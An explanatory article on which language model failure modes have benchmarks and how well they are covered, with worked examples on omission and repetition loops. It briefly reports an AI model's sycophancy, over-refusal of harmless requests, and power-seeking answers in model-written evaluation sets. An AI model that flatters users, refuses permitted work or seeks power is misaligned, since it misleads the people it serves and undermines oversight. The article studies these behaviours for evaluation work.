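# Which language model failure modes have benchmarks, and how well the benchmarks cover them

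## Failure modes, benchmarks and three kinds of coverage

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one small piece at a time. Some errors in that text are so common that researchers have named them. A model may repeat the same sentence until it reaches its length limit, favour an option because it comes first in a list, give two incompatible answers to the same question, or agree with a user who is mistaken, which is called sycophancy. To measure how often these errors occur, researchers build benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. A failure that has a benchmark can still go unmeasured, either because the benchmark tests only one form of it or because nobody has run the benchmark on the models people now use.

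The small pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one (this step is sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product with one factor per token, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

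P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Sampling usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Each token also becomes input for the tokens after it, so an early mistake or a repeated phrase can affect the rest of the output.

A model that has only been pretrained, on vast amounts of text, continues whatever text it receives. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then went on to senators, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. This further training, called post-training, includes a stage based on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers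 then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is only a proxy for what people want, so optimising it too hard can create new faults, such as needlessly long answers. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that this reasoning can become repetitive or unproductive.

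### What counts as a failure mode

A failure mode is a recurring, describable way in which a model's output goes wrong. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a failure case, which is one test on which the model gave an incorrect output. The paper also requires the cases in a failure mode to share an error mechanism or underlying cause. This is a reasonable aim, but causes are hard to identify from a transcript.

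*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how hard it can be to measure one type of failure separately from others. Beesetty tried to measure a failure he named Compositional Collapse, in which the model mentions a necessary part of a maths problem and then drops or misapplies it. He collected 2,316 graded answers from twelve models in eleven languages and had a language model record the evidence for each type of failure. Half of the failures (50.1%) showed evidence for more than one type. His classifier kept the first type that matched, so Collapse made up between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures, depending on the order of the checks.

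Beesetty then asked native speakers to judge 179 of the answers and measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between the humans and the judging model was 0.932 on whether the final answer was right, but only 0.093 on whether the failure was Collapse. Two rounds of human raters agreed on Collapse at 0.659 where both gave a definite verdict. When the judging model received the humans' instructions word for word, its agreement with the second round rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The earlier disagreement came from the lack of a definition that different raters could apply in the same way. It is therefore safer for a benchmark to define a failure mode by what appears in the output and leave its cause open.

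A missing capability is different from a failure mode. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) treats limitations in particular domains, where models underperform although people expect competence, as a separate category. A rough test is to change a detail that should not matter, such as the order of the answer options. If a model picks the right option when it is listed first but the wrong one when it is listed third, it has the knowledge and the presentation interfered. If it fails in every version, it probably cannot do the task. The distinction is not sharp, but it resembles one that evaluators already make. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, separates capability evaluations, which measure how well a model performs a task, from propensity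 evaluations, which measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way. Many failure modes are propensities, which the guide does not cover.

Not every harm is a failure of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate classes of risk. When a criminal asks for malware and receives working malware, the model has done what he wanted. The harm comes from his purpose, although the developer's safeguards may also have failed.

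Some cases are hard to classify. A single wrong total is only an error. If the model repeatedly drops the carried digit when adding long numbers, that is a failure mode, and if it cannot add long numbers however they are presented, it lacks the capability. Telling these apart requires a set of related sums. The test itself may also be at fault. Beesetty found that the Bengali and Chinese translations of some problems had lost an essential clause, so models correctly solved a different problem from the one in the answer key.

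Whether a refusal is a failure depends on the request, and the same wording can be right for one request and wrong for another. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is working as its developer intended, but a model that regularly declines to explain how to "kill" a frozen program, because the word sounds violent, has a failure mode called over-refusal.

A change of answer is likewise not always a failure. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and then accepts the user's correction that it is Canberra, it has done nothing wrong. If it first gives Canberra and then switches to Sydney because the user insists, that is sycophancy, the fault that OpenAI's tests failed to catch in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. A test that counted every change of answer as a failure would penalize a model for accepting a valid correction, and would give a perfect score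 to a model that never accepted any.

### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer.

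It helps to divide a benchmark for a failure mode more finely, into five parts. In a benchmark for the Canberra problem, the target behaviour is giving up a correct answer when the user objects without a reason. The items might be 500 factual questions, each with a reference answer and a scripted objection. The conditions are everything else about the run, including the instructions, the sampling settings, the length limit and the number of attempts at each item. The scoring rule determines whether one conversation counts as a failure, and the summary score might be the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned.

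The items in any benchmark are a sample from a much larger set of questions that its builders could have asked, as Bean and colleagues point out. A model that never gives in on 500 questions about capitals may still give in on questions about medicine. In its report AI 800-3, the US standards institute NIST therefore distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy over all similar items.

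Test conditions can change a score even when the model stays the same. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave Qwen and DeepSeek models competition maths problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. Of the 450 Qwen answers, 49 hit the limit before reaching a final answer, as did 5 of the 300 DeepSeek answers. When they raised DeepSeek's limit to 8,192 tokens, none of its answers did. Ordinary accuracy gives zero to an answer cut off by the limit, one the scoring program could not read, and one that was complete but wrong, although these are different events for anyone studying a particular failure mode.

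Exact matching works where there is one right answer. It is of little use for deciding whether a reply flatters the user or contradicts something ten paragraphs earlier, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs, for such cases. In the conference papers up to 2024 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% of benchmarks used an LLM judge at least in part, compared with 81.3% for exact matching. The International Network advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Such checks matter because results can change with the scoring method. When Yang and Hou sent answers that their scoring program had marked wrong to a panel of three LLM judges, DeepSeek moved from 7.89 percentage points behind Qwen to 6.89 ahead. They caution that the judges were not the only cause, since the panel saw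 70 DeepSeek answers from that comparison and only 24 from Qwen.

### Dedicated benchmarks and other evidence

A dedicated benchmark is a fixed set of items and a scoring rule built to measure one named failure mode. Much of the evidence about failures comes from other sources.

General benchmarks sometimes reveal failure modes they weren't designed to measure. *Blind Spots* (2026) used an LLM judge to classify models' failed runs on command-line tasks by what went wrong. Repeating steps was among the most frequent faults for every model, and was more common in small models than in the larger GLM-5.2. However, the tasks were designed to measure whether models could complete them, and none isolates the circumstances that trigger repetition. The results also exclude runs in which a model repeated steps but still succeeded.

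Beesetty's work on Compositional Collapse is a one-off study. He took 22 problems, with only eight distinct structures among them, from an existing maths benchmark and wrote none of his own to provoke the failure. Such a study can show that a failure exists and can expose flaws in how others count it, but it does not provide a standing test for future models.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a fixed test is the right instrument at all, because models' errors shift as the models change, while the test keeps checking for the old errors. Their own program writes new questions in response to a model's earlier mistakes. Starting from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it found questions that Grok-4.1-fast failed 47% of the time and others that GPT-4o-mini failed 65% of the time. Their argument that fixed tests become outdated is a good one, but their method gives each model different questions,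 so the two percentages are not scores on a common test. Comparing one model with another, or with its own successor, requires fixed questions.

### Three kinds of coverage

Failure coverage is the share of failure modes on a stated list that have at least one dedicated benchmark. Content coverage is the share of a failure mode's known forms that a benchmark's items test. Model coverage is the share of a stated set of models that have a published score on a benchmark.

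The table below is invented. It lists four failure modes, each with four known forms, and five models, labelled A to E in order of release. Three of the failure modes each have one dedicated benchmark.

| Failure mode | Forms with items | Forms without items | Content coverage | Models with a score | Model coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | Whole answer | Switch midway; reasoning only; code comments only | 25% | A, B | 40% |
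| Faulty citation | Source does not exist; wrong author | Source does not support the claim; dead link | 50% | A | 20% |
| Dropped instruction | Length limit | Layout; forbidden word; instruction from many turns ago | 25% | None | 0% |
| Unfinished answer | No benchmark | List cut short; gaps in code; missing conclusion; second question ignored | None | None | None |

Three of the four failure modes have a benchmark, so failure coverage is 75%. Across the three benchmarks, content coverage averages 33% and model coverage averages 20%. Averages for the whole list should count the fourth failure mode as zero, which lowers them to 25% and 15%.

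Gaps in the coverage of forms and models also compound. Four failure modes with four forms each, across five models, make 80 combinations. Even assuming that every scored model ran all the items, only four combinations (5%) have a result: one form of wrong language on two models, and two forms of faulty citation on one. Someone deciding whether to use model E, the newest, has no scores to consult.

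Each percentage depends on its denominator, and people can disagree about every denominator. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025) lists fifteen failure modes and argues that existing benchmarks give little insight into stability, reproducibility or drift. One of the fifteen is performance that collapses because of cost constraints, which is a fault of a whole deployed system more than of a model's text. A list without such entries would give a different failure coverage for the same benchmarks. Content coverage has the further weakness of counting rare and common forms equally. It also captures only part of what Bean and colleagues call content validity, which is whether a test represents all the important aspects of a phenomenon.

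### Who runs the tests

First-party evaluation is testing by the model's developer, and third-party evaluation is testing by anyone else. Outside institutes count as third parties even when the developer gives them access before release. Developers usually publish their own test results in a system card, a document released with the model. Some call a similar document a model card. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that people choosing a model commonly rely on these reported results instead of running tests themselves, and that even widely used cards differ in which evaluations they report.

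The distinction applies to each score, so one document can contain both first-party and third-party scores. Reuel and colleagues found that in 20 of 248 sources published after models' release, a developer had tested its own model alongside other companies' models. They counted the developer's results for its own model as first-party and its results for the others as third-party.

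## How a benchmark for one failure mode is built

Developers and outside testers follow much the same steps to build a benchmark for one failure mode. They define the behaviour, list its forms, gather items, add a control condition, choose a scoring rule, run a pilot, fix the settings, and report a rate with its uncertainty. For example, suppose someone wants to measure omission, in which a model leaves out a detail that the user required. Omission is a reasonable choice because ErrorAtlas, a catalogue of language model errors, describes it as understudied.

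### The behaviour and its forms

A working definition might have three parts: the user explicitly asks for a particular detail, the model finishes its answer, and the answer does not contain the detail. The first part excludes details that a thoughtful writer would have added unasked. The second excludes answers that hit the length limit. The definition should also exclude open refusals, because a model that declines to supply something has not overlooked it. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) measures omissions that often come from caution, including cases where a model withholds medical information from a patient but gives it to a doctor. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests a different skill, noticing what someone has deleted from a document.

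Bean and colleagues recommend stating exclusions of this kind, especially where people disagree about what a term means. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. They also advise measuring the components of a behaviour separately, which requires a list of its forms.

Earlier tests suggest where to look for the forms of omission. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several years of work on models given many instructions at once. IFScale, a 2025 test, asks models to write a business report that includes up to 500 listed words. When the list had all 500 words, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them, and most errors on long lists were omissions. With 150 to 200 words on the list, models missed the later ones more often. Another test spread requirements over a conversation of 20 turns, and the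 share that models fulfilled fell from 81% to 64%. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised it by 22.3 points on average, so part of the difficulty was finding them. In a third test, compliance fell most for requirements due at the end of the answer when the model also had a demanding task.

The omission benchmark could therefore cover four kinds of detail that a model might omit: a detail among many others, a detail late in a list, a detail from several turns earlier, and a detail due at the end of the answer. With 50 requests for each kind, it would have 200 items.

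### Where the items come from

Most benchmarks draw their items from more than one source. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 33.6% relied on a single source, 43.3% contained handwritten items, and 31.2% contained items generated by language models.

Writing items by hand gives the builder the most control over what each one tests. Gringras, a physician, wrote all 60 scenarios in IatroBench against published clinical guidelines and listed six to eight critical actions for each. *Beacon* (Pandey, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) contains 420 hand-curated prompts, each with a principled answer and a sycophantic one. The work is slow, so these sets tend to be small, and they reflect their writers' idea of a typical request.

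Tests built from real use can include requests that a test writer might never invent. Of the tests in Kutomanov's review, SEQUOR takes its constraints on style, language and format from real conversations, and AgentIF takes its instructions from real agent applications. The best model on AgentIF fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, but each instruction combines many constraints of different kinds, so it is hard to tell why. Kutomanov objects that in existing tests the difficulty of the task changes along with the number of instructions. In his own test, the model has to replace listed words in a meaningless text. A program checks every replacement, which makes the result precise, but hardly any user would set such a task. GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 of these replacement rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly.

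Altering existing questions takes less work than either. A builder can reword a question, swap the names in it or add a distracting sentence. Kutomanov describes a test by Dong and colleagues that did this with IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts whose instructions a program can check. A model received credit for a task only if it handled every variant. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) had already applied this rule to groups of similar questions. Scores fell by up to 61.8% of their original value in Dong's test, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model. Some of that drop comes from the scoring rule, since a model with an independent 95% chance of success on each of five variants would get all five right only 77% of the time. Altered questions also keep any faults in the originals, and models may have seen those originals in training.

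### Items written by models

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) introduced an early large collection of datasets. One of them holds about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as a model's inclination to seek power. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked.

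If the human-written and model-written questions measure the same inclination, a model should answer them alike. A 2024 audit of the dataset, *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, found large differences. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written power-seeking questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Across all categories, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. Yet when another model graded the questions one by one, the model-written ones scored higher, averaging 8.1 against 7.2 for the human-written ones. Questions can evidently look sound individually and still measure something different as a set. The auditors later narrowed the gap to two or three points with questions from a newer model, but only after steering that model towards the topics the human writers had chosen.

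Newer generators still produce faulty items. *YourBench* (2025) presents a tool for making custom question sets. Human reviewers judged about 85% of its questions valid after filtering. The models that wrote the most reliable questions, such as o3 mini, also tended to write the least varied ones. If 15% of the items in a 200-item benchmark were faulty, a model could fail all 30 of them without showing the behaviour under study. Huang and colleagues warn about this problem and restrict their own generator to questions with checkable answers.

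A second model is a weak check on an answer key. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) took 240 correct keys and either added two wrong answers or deleted two valid ones. When Qwen2.5-7B reviewed the keys, it caught 71% of the wrong additions but restored only 10% of the missing answers. A 72-billion-parameter model restored more of the missing answers, but only by also adding many unsupported ones. Human checking seems to help more. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests, found clearly fewer flaws where people had helped to write, translate or verify the items. One set of questions generated by a language model and corrected by people was among the better ones, though it still contained errors.

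Some tools now generate the whole test, including the conversation. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's open-source tool, which works in four stages. The person using the tool describes a behaviour, and a model first works out what to look for. It then invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour. Next, it plays the user and any software tools in conversation with the model under test. Finally, a judge model rates how strongly the behaviour appears in each transcript, from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues made tests of four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models.

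Bloom's developers checked these tests in two ways. On 40 transcripts that they had labelled by hand, the ratings of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their own. They also instructed models to display ten odd behaviours, such as growing steadily more cheerful, and Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model displayed about as much. These results are encouraging, but a model instructed to behave oddly is easy to detect, and detecting it doesn't show that Bloom could distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 10%. The results also depend on which model is used for the conversations. With GPT-5, the instructed and ordinary models differed by about one point on cheerfulness, compared with about six points with the other models.

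Bloom normally creates new scenarios on each run, so its output is a dedicated benchmark only if the user freezes the prompts, which is possible for single-turn tests. Gupta and colleagues caution that Bloom cannot guarantee that two cases differ by exactly one word. This limits its use for matched pairs, which depend on that precision.

### The control condition and the matched pair

A failure rate doesn't show why a model fails. If a model often omits the reply date from invitations, the other requirements may have crowded the date out, or the model may be bad at including dates. A matched pair separates these explanations. Its two versions share a topic, a task and the knowledge needed, so none of these can explain a difference between the answers.

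One item that tests for omissions has a full version and a control. In the full version, the user asks for an invitation to a staff picnic and lists ten things it must contain, including the reply deadline. The control is the same request with the deadline as its only requirement. If the model includes the deadline in the control but omits it from the full version, it was able to supply it.

Some details would make poor test items because models often get them wrong even when given only one instruction. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included required keywords 98% of the time when it received one instruction at a time, but it produced the required number of sentences only 73% of the time. A benchmark that used sentence counts would record many failures unrelated to the number of demands. Dates, prices and names are safer choices.

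The full picnic request is longer than the control, so length alone might cause the omission. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test of tool use. The tasks written entirely in English were shorter than those with Polish prompts, so the comparison of languages was partly a comparison of lengths. The researchers solved this by building long and short tasks in both language conditions. For the picnic, the builder could add a third version that matches the length of the full request but is padded with background that contains no requests.

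Realistic pairs are difficult to match this closely. IatroBench has 22 pairs in which a patient and a doctor raise the same clinical problem. Across five models, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse for omission than answers to doctors, on a scale from 0 to 4. But the two versions also differ in wording and tone, every pair differs in at least one clinical detail, and 14 pairs have different reference answers for the two versions, so Gringras attributes the gap to the framing as a whole. The results are good evidence that framing matters, but they don't show which part of the framing is responsible.

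Controls can also expose faults in the test items. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tests whether a model can use background text to choose the better of two sentences. The researchers ran every item again without the background. If models had still done better than chance, the sentences alone would have revealed the answer.

After collecting the answers, the builder needs to count how many verdicts changed in each direction. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) presents flawed problems about beams and disks under different conditions. Claude Opus 5 rejected all 40 problems in one condition and 19 in another, so 21 verdicts changed, all in the same direction. GPT-6-Luna's verdict changed on nine of 20 disk problems, a flip rate of 45%, but four changed one way and five the other, so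 it rejected 14 in one condition and 15 in the other. An exact McNemar test uses only the pairs that changed and calculates how often chance would split them at least as unevenly if both directions were equally likely. That probability is about one in a million for a split of 21 to 0, and 1 for a split of 4 to 5. These were secondary comparisons, and the main one, which the researchers had chosen before the first run, showed no difference.

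*PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of bias in refusals, summarises such counts as a direction of disagreement:

(b − c) / (b + c)

Here b is the number of prompts that a model refused only in the altered condition, and c is the number it refused only in the reference condition. When rejections are counted instead of refusals, the formula gives 1 for Opus 5 and −0.11 for GPT-6-Luna on the mechanical problems. The result must be reported with the flip rate, because the formula would also give 1 or −1 if only one pair in a thousand changed.

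GPT-6-Luna's nine changes might be a response to the conditions or just variation between runs. Repeating identical prompts helps to distinguish the two. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared the changes across three wordings of a question with the changes across three identical calls. The omission benchmark also needs repeated prompts, since a model might include the reply date in one run of the control and omit it in the next.

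### Scoring, piloting and fixing the settings

A program can score most omission items by searching the answer for the detail. It needs a list of acceptable forms, since "3 June" and "June 3rd" are both correct, and it will mark a correct answer wrong if the form used isn't on the list. The builder also has to decide whether "early June" counts. An LLM judge would handle unexpected wording better but makes its own errors. In one test that Kutomanov reviews, the share of answers that followed all ten instructions was 0.657 according to a judge and 0.213 according to a program.

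A pilot on a few dozen items reveals ambiguous requests and gaps in the scoring. Limit testing, a useful check suggested in the 2024 audit of the Perez questions, has a model deliberately give the best answer it can and then the worst. If its answer never changes, the question may be unclear or may always trigger a refusal.

Pilots can also distort the final rate. Apart from the controls, Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered a safety heuristic in at least four models during the pilots. This concentrates the test on cases where failure is likely, and Gringras limits his conclusions to such scenarios. Pilot results should normally stay out of the final analysis, because the builder may have adjusted the items after seeing them. In IatroBench, 540 of the 785 scores in one of the two evaluations came from a pilot, which Gringras reports as a departure from his registered plan.

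The builder then fixes the model version and the conditions of the run. A poor choice here can distort the comparison between paired questions. IatroBench limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and GPT-5.2 returned no text for 33.2% of the doctors' questions but none of the patients'. Nearly all the empty answers had used up the limit. The scoring rule treated an empty answer as the worst possible omission, so GPT-5.2 appeared to serve patients better than doctors. Without the empty answers, its scores favored doctors by 0.41, close to the average gap for the other models.

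### The rate and its uncertainty

Suppose a model supplies the detail in all 200 controls and omits it from 30 of the 200 full requests. Its failure rate is 15%, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 0.15 ± 0.05

or about 10% to 20%. A second model with 20 omissions would have a rate of 10%, but the totals alone would not establish that it was better, because the difference of five points has a margin of about 6.5 points either way. For one form of omission, with only 50 requests, a rate of 15% has an interval of roughly 5% to 25%. Halving the width takes four times as many items. Despite the simplicity of such calculations, only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

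The formula assumes that the items are independent. Twenty requests with ten scored details each are not 200 independent items, because one confusing request may lead the model to get several details wrong. Kutomanov cites Miller's finding that, on real datasets with related questions, correct standard errors can be about three times as large as those that assume independence. The interval also leaves out errors in the items and the scoring, which a larger sample would not remove.

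### Rare failures

If the model omits nothing in 200 requests, its failure rate could still be above zero. With a true rate of p, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.5%

If a model completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 clean runs. The same calculation gives 2,995 runs for a rate of 0.1%. Even at that rate, there would be about 1,000 omissions a day in a service that handles a million such requests daily.

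Kaur also considers how strongly a clean result, one with no failures, should count as evidence about a model's failure rate. On a test of 520 prompts, a model that fails once in 100 prompts is only about 0.07 times as likely to produce a clean result as one that fails once in 200, so a clean result is strong evidence against the higher rate. For rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77, and a clean result provides little evidence for either rate over the other. A test of ordinary size can therefore be informative about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones.

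One option is to choose items that provoke the failure more often. Kaur considers a procedure that exposes the fault in 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones. If bad models fail on one in 1,000 ordinary prompts and acceptable ones on one in 2,000, Kaur calculates that one run of the procedure without a failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure. A benchmark for omission might use requests with 50 required details, though the resulting failure rate would apply to such requests and not to everyday ones.

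A benchmark can also be built by generating a very large number of items. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this with templates for school maths problems. It uses importance sampling, which tests failure-prone inputs more often than they would normally occur and then corrects for the oversampling. With an evaluation size of one million, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of the problems from one template and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on 0.0614%. Where a model had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate was 0.00053%.

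Templates could also produce omission requests by changing the date or price, but 3,000 versions of the picnic invitation would bound the failure rate only for picnic invitations. Running the original 200 requests 15 times each would not provide 3,000 independent tests.

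## Repetition: loops and repeated text

A program can find repeated text without knowing the right answer, but deciding which repetition is a fault is harder. Faulty repetition also takes at least three forms, and a program that detects one can miss the others.

### The forms of repetition

In an exact loop, a model produces the same string of tokens or digits over and over, usually until it reaches the output limit.

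The second form occurs in the reasoning that many models write before they answer, when a model keeps returning to the same statement or failed attempt. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from AIME, an American maths contest for high-school students. The task was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open model, made a mistake with divisibility by 11 and reached a contradiction. It then started again several times, making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction each time.

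In the third form, a model writing a list starts repeating a single entry. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. When asked to name the 88 constellations, the smallest model gave 47 mostly correct entries and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41, while still numbering the list correctly to 88.

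Plenty of repetition is legitimate. Songs have choruses, and a user may ask for the letter "a" 100 times. Long reasoning is not a loop if each pass adds something, such as a new method or a check of an earlier result. This can be hard to judge, because a model may start repeating its reasoning before it repeats its wording. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's sentences by its internal activity as it wrote them. The same groups began to recur while the wording still differed, and exact repetition followed. A detector based on this kind of signal caught 64% to 76% of such loops before the text repeated, depending on the model, but it raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses.

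Sameness across separate answers is a different problem from repetition within one answer. If ten users ask for a joke and all get the same one, the model lacks variety, but none of the answers contains a loop. Researchers who study LLM judges also use "repetition stability" for whether a judge gives the same verdict on repeated runs.

### Counting repeated sequences

A common measure of repetition uses n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens:

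repetition = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

Suppose a model writes "the cat sat" four times. The 12 words contain nine 4-grams, and only three are distinct: "the cat sat the", "cat sat the cat" and "sat the cat sat". The score is 1 − 3/9, or about 0.67. Text with no repeated 4-gram scores 0.

Correct text can score higher than this loop. A multiplication table that runs from "1 × 1 = 1" to "12 × 12 = 144" has 720 numbers and symbols, of which only 61 are distinct. For single words or symbols (n = 1), the table scores 0.92 and the cat loop 0.75. With 4-grams, the table's score falls below 0.01, because almost every 4-gram in it has a different combination of numbers. But the first 300 decimal places of 1/7, which repeat the digits 142857, score 0.98 on sequences of four digits even though every digit is correct.

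The opposite error occurs with the list of constellations. The line number changes with every "Volans", so no 4-gram in that part of the list repeats, and that part scores 0. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore remove the numbering first and record a collapse when at least four consecutive lines are the same. They record an exact loop when a unit of 5 to 40 tokens occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the output. Human reviewers checked 81 outputs without seeing the program's results. Of the outputs the program flagged, 88% were real loops, and it found 82% of the loops in the sample. The program is accurate enough to compare rates that differ widely, but its errors could hide a small improvement.

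### Why loops came back

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, a 2020 paper by Holtzman and colleagues, showed that always favouring the most probable text can make a model's output generic and repetitive. Pipis and colleagues credit the paper with bringing repetition to wide attention. In the same year, Welleck and colleagues published unlikelihood training, which teaches a model to give repeated text a lower probability. Later research found that models repeat themselves more when their training data contains more repetition. Looping became less severe as models grew and developers improved the data.

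Severe looping returned with reasoning models. Their training data includes backtracking, restating and rechecking, and a model can do any of these indefinitely. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, allowing up to 30,000 tokens per response. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. A response counted as a loop if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

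All nine models looped at low temperatures, and larger models looped less than smaller ones of the same family. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on responses from its R1 model, the 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of responses and the 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. Models also looped more on harder problems. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and 13% of responses to the easiest.

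OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on responses from a larger model, QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses overall, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. If it had learned QwQ-32B's behaviour perfectly, it would not have looped more often, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a major cause of looping.

They propose two ways in which such errors lead to loops. In the first, the right next step is hard to learn and starting again is easy to learn. Suppose that the right step comes next in 70% of the training examples and starting again in the other 30%, but the model cannot tell the right step from four wrong ones. It spreads the 70% evenly over all five, giving each 14%. Starting again, at 30%, is now the most probable choice, so at temperature zero the model always starts again.

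To test this, the researchers trained small models to find a path through a simple diagram with five branches. At temperature zero, the models kept returning to the start and reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing a branch at random.

In the second explanation, the model has no hard choice to make. Pipis and colleagues trained another model on examples in which one of the five branches was chosen at random. Small errors made certain branches more likely than others, and the most likely branch was the same on about 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. At temperature zero, the model kept going down branches it had already tried. Training examples that favoured unvisited branches removed these loops. The experiments show that either mechanism can cause loops, but Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that several causes probably act together in real models and are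 hard to separate.

### Two benchmarks called LoopBench

Duan and colleagues published LoopBench in January 2026. It has 700 items, all written by GPT-5, with 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks involve long calculations, such as finding a root to hundreds of decimal places, and four are puzzles that require the model to keep track of many steps. The instructions tell the model to write out every step.

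The benchmark has two measures. The numerical loop rate is the share of responses in which a repeating group of digits fills more than 500 tokens. The statement loop rate is the share in which the same sentence or group of sentences recurs more than a set number of times. The researchers tested 20 open models and six commercial services, running the services both with and without reasoning. They compared the results with those on AIME 2025 and on 200 questions from SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions. The table gives some of the rates. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the commercial services at their default settings.

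| Model | AIME 2025, all loops | SuperGPQA, all loops | LoopBench, numerical | LoopBench, statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 7.5% | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.7% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 1.0% | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 0% | 0.5% | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
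| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 4.4% | 0.3% |

LoopBench triggers loops that ordinary benchmarks rarely show. The loop rates of zero on AIME 2025 are weak evidence, though, because the test has only 30 problems, and a model with a true rate of almost 10% could still finish a run without looping. Numerical loops affect every kind of model, while statement loops occur mostly in open reasoning models.

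Duan and colleagues report no significant relationship between a model's size and its tendency to loop, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Larger size probably reduces looping in some model families and not in others. In Duan and colleagues' results for the R1-Distill-Qwen family, the total loop rate falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. In the Qwen3 family, it stays between 27% and 31%.

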